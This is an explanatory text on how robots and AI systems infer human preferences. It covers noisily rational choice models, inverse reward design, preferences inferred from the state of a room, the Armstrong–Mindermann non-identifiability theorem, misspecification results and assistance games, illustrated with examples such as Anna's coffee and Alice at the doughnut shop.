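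The walk matters a great deal because people reveal more about their preferences when they give something up. If she values the walk at −3 units, the coffee itself is worth 5 units more than tea under A and 2 more under B. If both drinks were on the kitchen counter, she would very probably take coffee under either hypothesis, and seeing her do so would raise the probability of A only from 50 to 53 per cent.

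The 97 per cent figure also depends on treating the three walks as independent choices. If the kettle was broken all week, or if Anna formed a habit on Monday and didn't think about it again, the second and third walks add little evidence about her preferences, and the robot is more confident than it should be.

This model also partly solves the problem of a reward that is zero everywhere. A perfectly rational person with that reward could take coffee every day, but a noisily rational one would take it with probability one half each morning. If Anna takes coffee ten mornings out of ten, that record is nearly 300 times as likely under hypothesis A as under the zero reward.

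Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' 2016 paper on assistance games distinguishes learning a person's reward function from adopting it. A robot that watches people in the morning can learn that they want coffee, but it should use that knowledge to serve them rather than come to want coffee for itself.

### How reliable is Anna?

When choices unfold over many steps, the value of an action includes everything it leads to. The robot must therefore work out, for each candidate reward function, what Anna could expect to gain from each action. This planning takes most of the computing time. The robot must also assume a value of β, and its conclusions from the same walks depend heavily on that value.

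| β | Chance of coffee under A | Chance of coffee under B | Belief in A after one walk | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 48% | 54% | 61% |
| 1 | 88% | 27% | 77% | 97% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 5% | 95% | over 99.9% |

Anna's choices become random as β approaches 0, and the robot learns nothing from them, however many it observes. As β grows, she approaches perfect rationality, and a single choice can almost rule out a hypothesis.

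Watching her for longer cannot separate β from the size of the reward, because the formula contains only their product. The robot therefore cannot tell whether she has a mild preference that she follows carefully or a strong one that she follows carelessly. For example, she chooses coffee 88 per cent of the time if it is worth 2 units more than tea and β is 1, but also if it is worth 20 units more and β is 0.1.

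This is harmless for one person with one β, because the unit of utility is arbitrary. But people are more careful about some choices than others. If Anna thinks hard about her coffee and grabs whatever is nearest for lunch, a robot that assumes the same β for both will underestimate how much she cares about lunch.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives an argument for this formula beyond convenience. It starts from a person whose choices fall short of the best option by some fixed amount on average. Under hypothesis A with β at 1, Anna loses 2 units on 12 per cent of mornings, an average loss of 0.24. Of all the ways of choosing that have the same average loss, the formula is the most spread-out, so it adds no further assumption about how she goes wrong. Jeon and colleagues conclude that the formula is equivalent to Herbert Simon's idea that people settle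 for an option that is good enough. That seems too strong, because a person who settles for good enough may make the same mistake every time, and the formula does not allow for such systematic errors.

The inference also depends on how one counts the options. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection to a choice model of the same form. If Anna's kitchen holds two identical mugs of tea instead of one, the formula counts tea twice. One walk for coffee then raises the probability of hypothesis A to 84 per cent instead of 77, although the second mug provides no evidence about her tastes. Demonstrations are especially prone to this problem, because a robot arm can follow thousands of nearly identical paths.

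### Pushes, orders and switches

The coffee calculation also works for many kinds of behaviour besides picking a drink. To apply it to another kind, according to Jeon and colleagues, the robot needs a list of what the person could have done and a rule that turns each item into something the robot might do. It needs the rule because its reward function scores the robot's movements, not the person's words or pushes. The example below is a robot that carries things across a room with a rug in it.

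| What Anna does | What else she could have done | What the robot compares |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two routes | Picked the other | The two routes |
| Demonstrates a route | Demonstrated any other | Her route with every other route |
| Pushes the arm aside | Pushed it differently | The planned route, bent smoothly to fit each push |
| Says "avoid the rug" | Given another instruction | The average route that obeys each instruction |
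| Switches the robot off | Done nothing | Stopping here with carrying on |
| Scolds the robot | Praised it | The route she expected with the route it took |

The meaning of an instruction depends on what else Anna could have said. Standing still is one way of obeying "do not go into the water", but if Anna had wanted the robot to stand still, she could have said so. A robot that takes the other instructions into account will infer that she wants it to keep going and stay dry. Scolding is in the table as a comparison because experiments have found that people praise and punish a robot relative to what they expected of it, not on an absolute scale.

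When a person's options are not stated, a system can also be wrong about what they were, as Jeon and colleagues acknowledge. If Anna never noticed the tea in her kitchen, she was choosing between coffee and nothing, so her choice of coffee is almost no evidence of whether she prefers it to tea.

Since the same formula describes all these kinds of behaviour, the robot can combine them by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate β for each kind. It can also choose which kind to ask for next. Jeon and colleagues tested this in eight simulated grid worlds, four for learning and four for testing, with 50 different true reward functions. Over ten rounds of questions, demonstrations ruled out the most candidate reward functions at the start, while comparisons were more useful later for refining the estimate. A robot that could ask for either learned a more accurate reward than one that asked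 only for demonstrations, and it needed fewer rounds than one that asked only for comparisons. The simulated people never made mistakes, so the experiment gives little guidance on when a real person's tiredness or confusion would change the best question.

### A designer's reward as a clue

Writing a reward function is something people do, so it can be evidence too. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, asked what a robot should conclude from the reward function that its designer gave it. They assumed that designers think of particular settings and write something that works well there. The chance that a designer writes a certain reward function is then proportional to

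exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in the settings the designer had in mind).

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot that has to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The designer expects only dirt and grass and never thinks about lava. A robot that takes the written reward literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest way. But on a map without lava, any penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour. The written reward is therefore no evidence that lava is harmless, and a robot that takes this into account stays as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

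A robot that is uncertain about the penalty for lava could still enter it. If the robot expects no further evidence, it acts on its average estimate, and the average penalty for lava could easily be zero. The researchers therefore made the robot cautious by having it draw a sample of reward functions that fitted the evidence and rate each square by the lowest reward that any of them gave it.

The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, while the test maps were 5 per cent lava. The cautious robot entered lava much less often than the literal one. In another test, it had two sensors that had always agreed in training but disagreed about lava, which one registered as grass and the other as the target. The robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed. In a harder version, it had no label for lava and received only 50 numbers for each square, but it still mostly kept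 out of the lava. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target before the robot could treat it as uncertain.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that this caution would make the robot avoid an unexpected pot of gold just as it avoids lava. They suggest that it should ask the designer instead. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this suggestion. The robot shows the designer several reward functions and asks which is best for the training setting, choosing its questions to learn as much as possible. In the experiments, this method did substantially better in new settings than learning from a single written reward.

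Jeon and colleagues tried a similar mixture on a simulated robot arm that had to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. They began with 1,371 possible weightings of these goals. A written reward that worked in two settings left many weightings possible, and some of them sent the arm too close to the person in other settings. After one improved path and one comparison, every remaining weighting produced the right path in all four settings.

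### The unbroken vase

A robot can learn something about people's preferences before it sees anyone act. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of a house of cards. Anyone who finds one knows not to knock it down, because it could not have built itself and somebody must have cared enough to build it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) developed a method based on this reasoning in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*.

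"Preferences Implicit in the State of the World" uses the main example of a robot that Alice asks to go to a purple door. A vase stands on the shortest path, and she forgets to mention it. However, Alice has already been walking around the room, and the vase is still intact. Suppose that someone who didn't care about the vase would break it on half of her crossings, and someone who did care would break it on one crossing in a hundred. The chance of the vase surviving five crossings would be about 3 per cent if Alice didn't care and 95 per cent if she did. A robot that began with even odds should therefore be about 97 per cent sure that she cares.

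Assuming that Alice is noisily rational, the algorithm adds up, for each candidate reward function, the probability of every past that could have led to the present state of the room. It looks for the candidate that makes this state most likely. The robot acts on a weighted sum of that reward and the one in its instructions. Shah and colleagues compared this robot in small grid worlds with one that only followed its instructions, one that avoided changing anything, and one that avoided making any state of the world unreachable.

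| Task | Instructions only | Avoids change | Keeps states reachable | Infers from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go round a vase | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leave a moving toy train unbroken | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pick apples without being asked | No | No | No | Yes |
| Put a fresh battery in the train without being asked | No | No | No | Yes |
| Go round a vase far from Alice's usual path | No | Yes | Yes | No |

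The robot that avoided change immediately broke the toy train, because a broken train stays where it is. The inferring robot saw two apples in a basket, inferred that Alice had been picking them, and kept picking them. It also learned to use the batteries, but partly for the wrong reason, because it could not tell whether Alice wanted the train to run or disliked having batteries around.

In the last row, the robot walked straight through the vase because Alice had never had a reason to go near it, so the unbroken vase was no evidence about her preferences. The robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered histories in which the vase had been in her way. The robot also needs to know roughly how long she has been there. Two apples in a basket after a few minutes suggest that she wants apples, but two after a whole day suggest that she hardly cares.

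Shah and colleagues gave the robot a complete description of how its world works and a list of the features that might matter. In *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), Lindner and colleagues provided less of this information, instead training neural networks to find useful features and infer which actions led to a given state. In a physics simulator, their algorithm could reproduce a skill from a single state in a demonstration of it.

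Preferences are harder to infer from real rooms. Dirty dishes in a sink also result from what people did, and a robot that underestimates how tiresome washing up is may conclude that the family likes them there. People also care about some things that their actions did not produce. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people want to keep but did not put there. A machine able to change the atmosphere would have to account for such preferences, though a household robot can ignore them.

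### Learning the human model from examples

In all these methods, a researcher specifies the model of human behaviour, usually the noisily rational one. A neural network could instead learn how rewards relate to behaviour. It would train on many examples of behaviour, each paired with the reward function behind it, until it could predict the reward function from the behaviour. This could work even when the behaviour is clumsy, badly planned or meant as a signal, as long as the training examples include behaviour of that kind.

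The examples are hard to get because somebody has to know the right reward for each one. For a task such as stacking blocks, a researcher can tell people what to aim for and record what they do. But nobody can label a person's behaviour with her true preferences over whole lives.

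## Why choices alone do not settle what a person wants

Suppose Anna smokes every day. She may like smoking, or she may prefer not to smoke but give in to cravings. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, but they call for opposite kinds of help. A person's behaviour depends on both what she wants and how she turns her wants into action. A robot that sees only her behaviour can't determine what she wants, because different combinations of the two can produce the same behaviour.

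Even if Anna tells the robot that she wants to quit, the robot needs some assumption about when people mean what they say, because speech is behaviour too. The usual inference methods avoid this problem by assuming that people are rational or noisily rational, which fixes one of the two numbers in advance.

### Planners and rewards

The difficulty has a precise form, which Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) set out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function R and a *planner* p, a rule that takes any reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and bad habits. A planner and a reward function are compatible with Anna's policy π if

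p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann then suppose that the robot already knows what Anna would do in every possible situation, so watching her would teach it nothing more. It still cannot tell which planner and reward function are hers. Here are three explanations of her walk for coffee when she has tea at home.

| Planner | Coffee is worth | Tea is worth | What Anna does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: does what earns most | 1 | −1 | Walks for coffee |
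| Anti-rational: does what earns least | −1 | 1 | Walks for coffee |
| Indifferent: walks for coffee whatever the reward | Anything | Anything | Walks for coffee |

The anti-rational explanation works in general. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that reverses the sign of the reward and then does what p would do, so that −p(R) = p(−R). If we give it the reversed reward −R, the two minus signs cancel:

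−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

For every account that fits Anna's behaviour, there is therefore another that fits it equally well, in which she wants exactly the opposite and reliably fails to get it. The indifferent planner fits her behaviour with any reward function.

Other ambiguities in behaviour are less serious. Doubling every reward leaves Anna's ranking of her options unchanged, and if two rewards explain a rational person's choices equally well in one setting, we can often tell them apart by watching her in others. More settings don't help with the present problem, because the rival explanations predict the same choices in every setting.

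Tom Everitt and colleagues proved that if the robot cannot rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, its loss under some reward function will be at least half the largest possible loss. Suppose it must pour Anna either coffee or tea, each worth between −1 and 1 to her. Pouring the wrong drink can leave her 2 units worse off than the right one would. The robot's safest choice is to toss a coin, and even that can leave her 1 unit worse off on average.

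### Why the simplest explanation is no help

Scientists also face endless hypotheses that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simpler ones, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Under the corresponding prior, each additional binary digit in that program halves the explanation's probability.

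Running a planner on its reward function produces Anna's policy. A program for any compatible pair is therefore, with a small addition, also a program for her policy, and so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But several useless pairs are hardly more complicated than the policy:

- a planner that returns Anna's policy whatever the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere;
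- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever Anna would do and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever Anna would do and 0 for anything else.

Anyone with a program for the policy can write each of these by adding a few lines. The true pair has to contain more, because it specifies how far Anna falls short of what she wants in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The true pair would have to include the correct size of that effect for Anna, along with every other bias she has. If the true pair takes only 20 more bits than a useless pair, the prior makes it about a million times less likely.

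The proof assumes that the planner can be any rule and that the robot has only behaviour as evidence. It also assumes a reasonable programming language, in which reversing a sign or finding the largest of several numbers takes little code. Without this assumption, someone could design a language in which the single digit 0 encoded the true pair of planner and reward function. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not change the result.

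Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the true pair is complicated, and they offer evidence for it. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People disagree about which answer to Allais's lottery problem is rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side. Nobody has yet found a simple method for separating what people want from the mistakes they make. This evidence makes the conjecture plausible, though the failure to find a simple method is weak evidence that none exists.

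Even if the conjecture is false, the mirror image remains. Reversing two signs takes very little code, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish what Anna wants from its opposite. We could remove the mirror image with the modest assumption that people get what they want more often than they would by chance, but that would still leave the reward of 1 for whatever Anna does. Under that reward, she never makes a mistake and wants every cigarette she smokes, so a robot that accepted it could never help her quit. To rule it out, the robot needs some assumption about which of her actions are mistakes.

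### Temptation and closed shops

People judge one another's preferences all the time and often agree, although the theorem applies to them too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share *normative assumptions* about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that people cannot have learned these from observation alone. A robot would also need normative assumptions to infer a person's preferences from their choices.

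Designers could start by listing known human weaknesses. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, allowed for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a person divides the value of something d days away by 1 + kd. If k is 1, Anna would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, since she values tomorrow's money at 110/2 = $55. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because 110/32 is more than 100/31. On day 30, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

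One example is a small town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice takes the shortest route to the café, passes the farther doughnut shop on the way, and goes in. If she had wanted a doughnut from the start, she would have gone to the nearer branch, and if she had wanted the café, she would have kept walking. An algorithm that assumes noisy rationality has to treat part of her route as a random error. Hyperbolic discounting explains the whole route, because Alice prefers the café from a distance but changes her preference when she reaches the doughnut shop. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop.

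Evans and colleagues' algorithm calculates the probability of many combinations of preferences, beliefs and weaknesses. It infers that Alice either chooses very erratically or prefers the café, though not by enough to resist a doughnut. In another test, someone ate doughnuts on two trips and went to the café on one, yet the algorithm gave a 59 per cent probability that the person preferred the café.

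Evans and colleagues also asked people to judge the same behaviour. After the three trips, 54 per cent of 50 subjects thought the person preferred the café, which is consistent with an even split. A different experiment provides better evidence. Its 120 subjects knew that the walker was well informed and had usually gone to the café before. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's.

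A person's choices may also reflect false beliefs. If the noodle shop is closed, Beth may have been heading there because she didn't know that. When other subjects had no information about what the walkers knew, their explanations more often involved mistaken beliefs or ordinary preferences than temptation. Researchers have also tried to infer false beliefs about how the world works. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a method by Gong and Zhang that infers these beliefs together with the person's reward function.

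Modeling human weaknesses helps a robot infer preferences only if the model includes the relevant ones. Suppose a student starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline after several late nights. A robot that models only hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing late at night and delete her draft so that she can do it again.

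### Learning the biases from data

The student example comes from Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019). In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, they tested the alternative by having a neural network learn the planner from examples. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they still had to make some assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and either that the robot knows the true reward in some tasks or that the person is close to rational.

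They simulated 12 kinds of people moving around grids of 14 by 14 squares, with rewards or penalties on seven squares in each grid. Some gave in to temptation, looked only a short way ahead or misjudged risks, and half of the 12 kinds also made random errors. The robot learned from 8,000 demonstrations. The table shows the reward it earned by acting on what it had inferred, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

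| The robot's human model | Person who chooses perfectly | Person who errs at random | Person who errs at random and gives in to temptation | Average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes perfect choices | 87.3 | 8.5 | 52.8 | 67.0 |
| Assumes noisy rationality | 73.9 | 90.7 | 77.3 | 79.7 |
| Learns the planner, knowing some true rewards | 86.9 | 91.4 | 98.5 | 89.5 |
| Learns the planner, starting from perfect choices | 88.5 | 91.3 | 75.8 | 86.4 |
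| Learns the planner with neither advantage | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Assumes near-perfect choices, with exact planning | 98.1 | 8.7 | 47.7 | 71.9 |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming either standard model. When nothing tied the planner to rationality or to known rewards (the fifth row), the inferred rewards were almost useless, roughly as the theorem would suggest.

The methods in all but the last row used a neural network that only approximates planning. Shah and colleagues conclude that this approximation hurts performance more than learning the biases helps. Their figures support this only for people who make no random errors, for whom exact planning gave the best results even when they had other biases. When people made random errors, exact planning sometimes failed badly, and its overall average is well below that of the learned planners. Real people make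 random errors, so the case for learning biases is stronger than Shah and colleagues suggest.

Achieving the best average required true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations, and nobody could supply those labels for whole lives. These methods also assume that the way a person chooses stays fixed, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops that assumption.

### Looking inside the head

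The theorem assumes that a robot learns only from what people do, but a robot could also use information about how they think. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only four tens can beat. Bob is betting as though he has them, and she calls. If she wants money, she has looked at the odds and expects to win. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, she has taken his confidence as a sign that he has the tens and expects to lose. Her action is the same under both reward functions, even though they are exact opposites in this hand.

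An observer could tell which she wants from her reasoning, since in one case she estimates her chances from the cards and in the other from Bob's manner. But to follow that reasoning by looking at her brain, the observer would have to know which signals stand for the cards, for Bob and for the chance of winning.

Stuart Armstrong has since proposed a research programme that takes this route. In the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he locates preferences in the small mental models that people use when they think. When Anna wonders whether to invite a friend to a film, she pictures the evening with and without the friend, and one picture seems better. Armstrong calls this a *partial preference* because she doesn't consider the rest of the universe.

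A machine would collect many partial preferences and combine them into a utility function. By default, it would add up Anna's preferences about the world. It would use a gentler method for her preferences about what sort of person to be, so that none lost too much, because Armstrong thinks they are more fragile. Anna's views about how to combine her preferences could override these defaults.

Armstrong expects contradictions in a person's preferences to be easier to handle than gaps. If an elected leader begins to act like a dictator, for example, the situation partly fits the idea of a tyranny, which people should resist, and partly that of a democratic government they dislike, which they should tolerate until the next election. Someone who has never considered such a case may not yet have a preference about it. Armstrong argues for avoiding futures so strange that people's moral categories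 no longer apply.

The programme assumes that people want what they picture as better, which is the kind of assumption the theorem requires. This is not obviously right, since Anna may well picture smoking as better during a craving. Armstrong also designed the defaults so that the procedure always reaches an answer. Where Anna's ranking has a gap, the answer comes from the defaults rather than from her.

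### What a wrong human model costs

Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that recorded human behaviour differs measurably from behaviour generated with the standard formulas. They think nobody will ever build an error-free model of human behaviour, except perhaps for very narrow tasks. The practical question is how much harm the errors do.

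In a 2017 post, Steinhardt and Evans gave the example of Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious job she cares about and leaves it until the last day. A rational person would do it at once or not at all. By the sixth day, an algorithm that modeled Alice as noisily rational assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the job. Even after she finished it, the algorithm's estimate of how much she cared was only slightly higher than at the start. An algorithm that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

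Checking a model's predictions may not reveal that it is wrong about what a person wants. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on day 100. A model that assumes she enjoys boring work predicts her correctly 99 per cent of the time. A model that includes her real goal could reach 100 per cent, but a few small mistakes about how she pursues it would make its predictions less accurate than the false model's.

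The robot can also be wrong about a person's options, as it would be if Anna had never noticed the tea in her kitchen. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied such mistakes in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) and found that some did no harm on average, while others led the robot to believe the opposite of the truth.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Oxford computer scientists Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied how much error in its model of human choice a robot with unlimited data can tolerate. They proved that it can tolerate none if it assumes people choose perfectly. It can tolerate more if it assumes they are noisily rational. Suppose that in every situation Anna sometimes takes each action but takes the best ones most often. The robot then learns a reward function with the right optimal behaviour for that environment, even if her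 choices don't follow the model's formula. But if it also has to rank all the less good policies correctly, the only error it can tolerate is a wrong value of β, the measure of how reliably she chooses.

Both models also require the robot to know Anna's discount factor and how her world works. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank every policy alike. However close the assumed discount factor is to the true one, the difference between the inferred and true rewards cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5, where the two are almost unrelated. The same holds for small mistakes about how the world works.

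A short calculation shows how a tiny mistake can matter so much. Give every state a number Φ, and add

γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state)

to the reward for each step. With a discount factor of γ, these additions cancel from one step to the next, apart from a constant that depends only on the starting state, so Anna's behaviour doesn't change. If the discount factor is really γ′, every arrival in a state leaves (γ − γ′)Φ uncancelled. Suppose the two factors are 0.950 and 0.949, and Φ is 10,000 for the café and 0 everywhere else. Each arrival at the café then adds 10 units, which could easily outweigh Anna's taste for coffee. Two reward functions that are equivalent under one discount factor can therefore differ enormously under another that is almost the same.

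Such a reward function is strange, though, because it has huge entries that nearly cancel out. A robot whose prior made that function very unlikely would usually avoid the mistake. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the candidate reward functions might make the inference work, but the restricted set would still have to contain the true one.

In their results on small errors in the observed behaviour, an error that counts as the largest possible may do the person little harm. If Anna picks coffee 50.1 per cent of the time but is recorded as picking it 49.9 per cent of the time, her inferred preference is reversed, which is the largest possible error on their scale. The reversal hardly hurts her if she barely cares which drink she gets. It would hurt her if she cared a great deal and chose carelessly, and the robot cannot rule that out.

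More favourable results depend on stronger assumptions. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, showed that small biases picked by an adversary can produce arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model, and tests with simulated and human data supported this. Skalse and Abate object that one of these assumptions is hard to interpret and that another, that only one reward function fits best, usually fails in practice.

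*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee for a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the goal. If some reward function close to the true one explains the person's behaviour in every environment, the learned reward works about as well in new environments as the demonstrator does. The guarantee covers someone who slightly misjudges how much speed matters when parking a car, but it covers Alice in the doughnut shop only if a reward function close to her real one would lead a noisily rational person along the same route.

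These results are compatible because small errors in the human model do limited damage when they resemble small changes in what the person wants, and can do great damage otherwise. A designer cannot tell from behaviour alone which kind of error a robot is making, because that depends on the true reward.

### Mistakes that reveal preferences

Irrational behaviour can reveal more about what a person wants than rational behaviour does. Suppose there are two prizes beyond a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever prize she prefers, so her choice doesn't reveal her preference. An optimist underestimates the danger and heads for the prize she likes more. Chan, Critch and Dragan use this example in *Human irrationality* (2021), which simulated people with several biases. With a correct model of the bias, a robot could learn more from some irrational people than from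 perfectly rational ones. But treating a biased person as noisily rational did far more harm than the bias itself. Sometimes the robot would have done better to ignore the person's behaviour and keep its prior.

The benefit therefore depends on knowing which mistakes a person makes, and often when she makes them. The problem also arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce answers that people rate highly. Standard methods use one value of β for all ratings. Some newer methods lower β for questions likely to trigger a bias, but this also gives less weight to raters who were not biased. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) therefore varies β with each response.

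### Language models as human models

Tests suggest that language models are poor models of human decision-making, even though they have learned from an enormous amount of human writing. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) compared them with people on psychological decision tasks. The models distorted probabilities in systematic ways, but overall they chose more rationally and consistently than people do. A robot that used such a model to predict Anna would expect her to make too few mistakes, and would treat some of the mistakes she did make as preferences. The training that turns a language model into an assistant seems to widen this gap between models and people, an effect reported in the title of *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026).

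Better imitation would not solve the problem, because a language model that predicted Anna perfectly would only give the robot her policy, which Armstrong and Mindermann's robot has from the start. A language model could be more useful for working out why she acts, because people often explain one another's behaviour in writing, including remarks about temptation, ignorance and regret. It could supply the kind of normative assumptions that Evans and colleagues' subjects used to explain Alice's route. But those assumptions vary between people and cultures, so the robot's conclusion about whether Anna wants the cigarette would depend partly on whose explanations the model had learned.

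## The assistance game

Most methods for inferring preferences have the robot watch Anna while she behaves as though it were not there. But if she knows that the robot will act on what it learns from her, she has a reason to behave differently, and the robot should take that into account when interpreting her behaviour. An assistance game models her decisions and the robot's as a single problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues originally called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

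### The parts of the game

In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) illustrate the game with a small kitchen. A person, whom we'll call Anna, wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one unit of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes), but she cannot tell the robot which. The definition of the game has eight parts.

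| Part | Symbol | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| States | S | How much of each ingredient is ready |
| The person's actions | Aᴴ | Prepare one unit of bread, meat or tomatoes, or do nothing |
| The machine's actions | Aᴿ | The same four |
| Transitions | T | The probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions |
| Reward parameters | θ, from a set Θ | Soup or sandwich; only Anna sees which |
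| Shared reward | R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | 1 if they make the meal Anna wants, otherwise 0 |
| Prior | P₀ | The probability of each starting state and each θ, say 50 per cent for soup |
| Discount factor | γ | How much less a later reward counts |

Before play begins, a starting state and a value of θ are drawn at random from the prior. Anna and the robot both know the prior, but only Anna learns θ.

1. Anna and the robot look at the kitchen, and each chooses an action.
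2. Both actions take effect, and each player sees what the other did. The transition probabilities determine the next state.
3. The round earns a reward, which counts equally for both players. Only Anna can see it, since otherwise the robot could often work out θ from the number.
4. The robot updates its belief about θ from what Anna did, as it did when she took out the lemon.

Some later versions have the players take turns instead. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, and the best pair maximises

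E[ R(s₀, a₀ᴴ, a₀ᴿ; θ) + γR(s₁, a₁ᴴ, a₁ᴿ; θ) + … ],

where the average covers the possible values of θ as well as the ways the world might go. Nothing in this formula rewards Anna for teaching or the robot for learning. They do these things only when doing so leads to a better meal.

Economists study a similar relationship between employers and employees, whose interests conflict because employees have desires of their own. The machine in an assistance game has no desires of its own, so it can work against Anna only when it lacks information.

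The prior limits what the robot can learn about θ, because the robot can never come to believe in a value that it ruled out at the start. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, first author on the 2016 paper, told Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, that a company with many customers could estimate a prior from data, while someone looking for the worst case should include as broad a set of reward functions as possible.

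### What the game adds to watching

The shared reward ensures that the robot serves Anna's wants without adopting them as its own. After watching her morning routine, it makes her coffee the next day while she washes her face. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the shared reward was only a minor change to inverse reinforcement learning.

A harder problem with inverse reinforcement learning is that it assumes Anna does each task as efficiently as she would alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that making coffee efficiently is a bad way to teach somebody to make it. A good teacher explains the steps, shows where the spare coffee is, and warns about leaving the pot on the hot plate. A good pupil asks what the steam button does and makes a few bad cups while learning. This behaviour makes no sense if one side only acts and the other only watches, but it can be the best strategy in an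 assistance game.

Part of the idea goes back to earlier work by Fern, Natarajan and colleagues. Their 2014 paper, *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, defined a *hidden-goal* Markov decision process, in which an assistant sees the world and a person's actions but not her goal. She might want to cook a certain dish or reach a certain computer folder, and the assistant tries to reduce the effort this takes her. All rewards are the person's, as in an assistance game. Fern and colleagues published an earlier version under the same title in 2007.

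In their model, the person follows a fixed rule that gives the probability of each action from the current state and her goal. The rule can be a poor one, and it doesn't depend on what the assistant believes, so she never acts in order to teach the assistant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead made the person a player who can take into account what the robot doesn't know when she plans.

### One planner instead of two players

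Giving the person this freedom seems to make the problem much harder. The robot needs a belief about what Anna wants. To predict the robot, Anna needs a belief about the robot's belief, the robot then needs a belief about hers, and so on. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) describes this regress and how the 2016 paper escapes it.

The solution is to imagine a coordinator who plans for both players. The coordinator sees only what both players see, which excludes θ. At each step it gives the robot an action and gives Anna a rule that assigns an action to each θ, such as "prepare tomatoes if you want soup and bread if you want a sandwich". Anna then takes the action for her own θ. Because the coordinator knows the rule, it can treat her action as evidence about θ and update its belief using Bayes' theorem.

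The coordinator therefore faces a POMDP with a single decision-maker. The hidden state combines the kitchen's state with θ, so 100 kitchen states and two possible meals give 200 hidden states. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that for every pair of policies in the assistance game, some policy in this POMDP earns the same total reward.

The coordinator and the robot have the same belief about θ because they have the same evidence. Earlier events in the evening can affect future rewards only through the current state of the kitchen and what they revealed about θ. If two evenings have led to the same kitchen and the same belief, the same plan is best for both, so the robot needs only the kitchen's current state and its belief about θ to choose a plan.

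General two-player problems with hidden information lack this shortcut. Each player may keep collecting private observations, and a plan has to specify what to do after every possible history of them. Known algorithms for the general problem take time that grows doubly exponentially. In an assistance game, the only private information is a single secret that Anna knows from the start.

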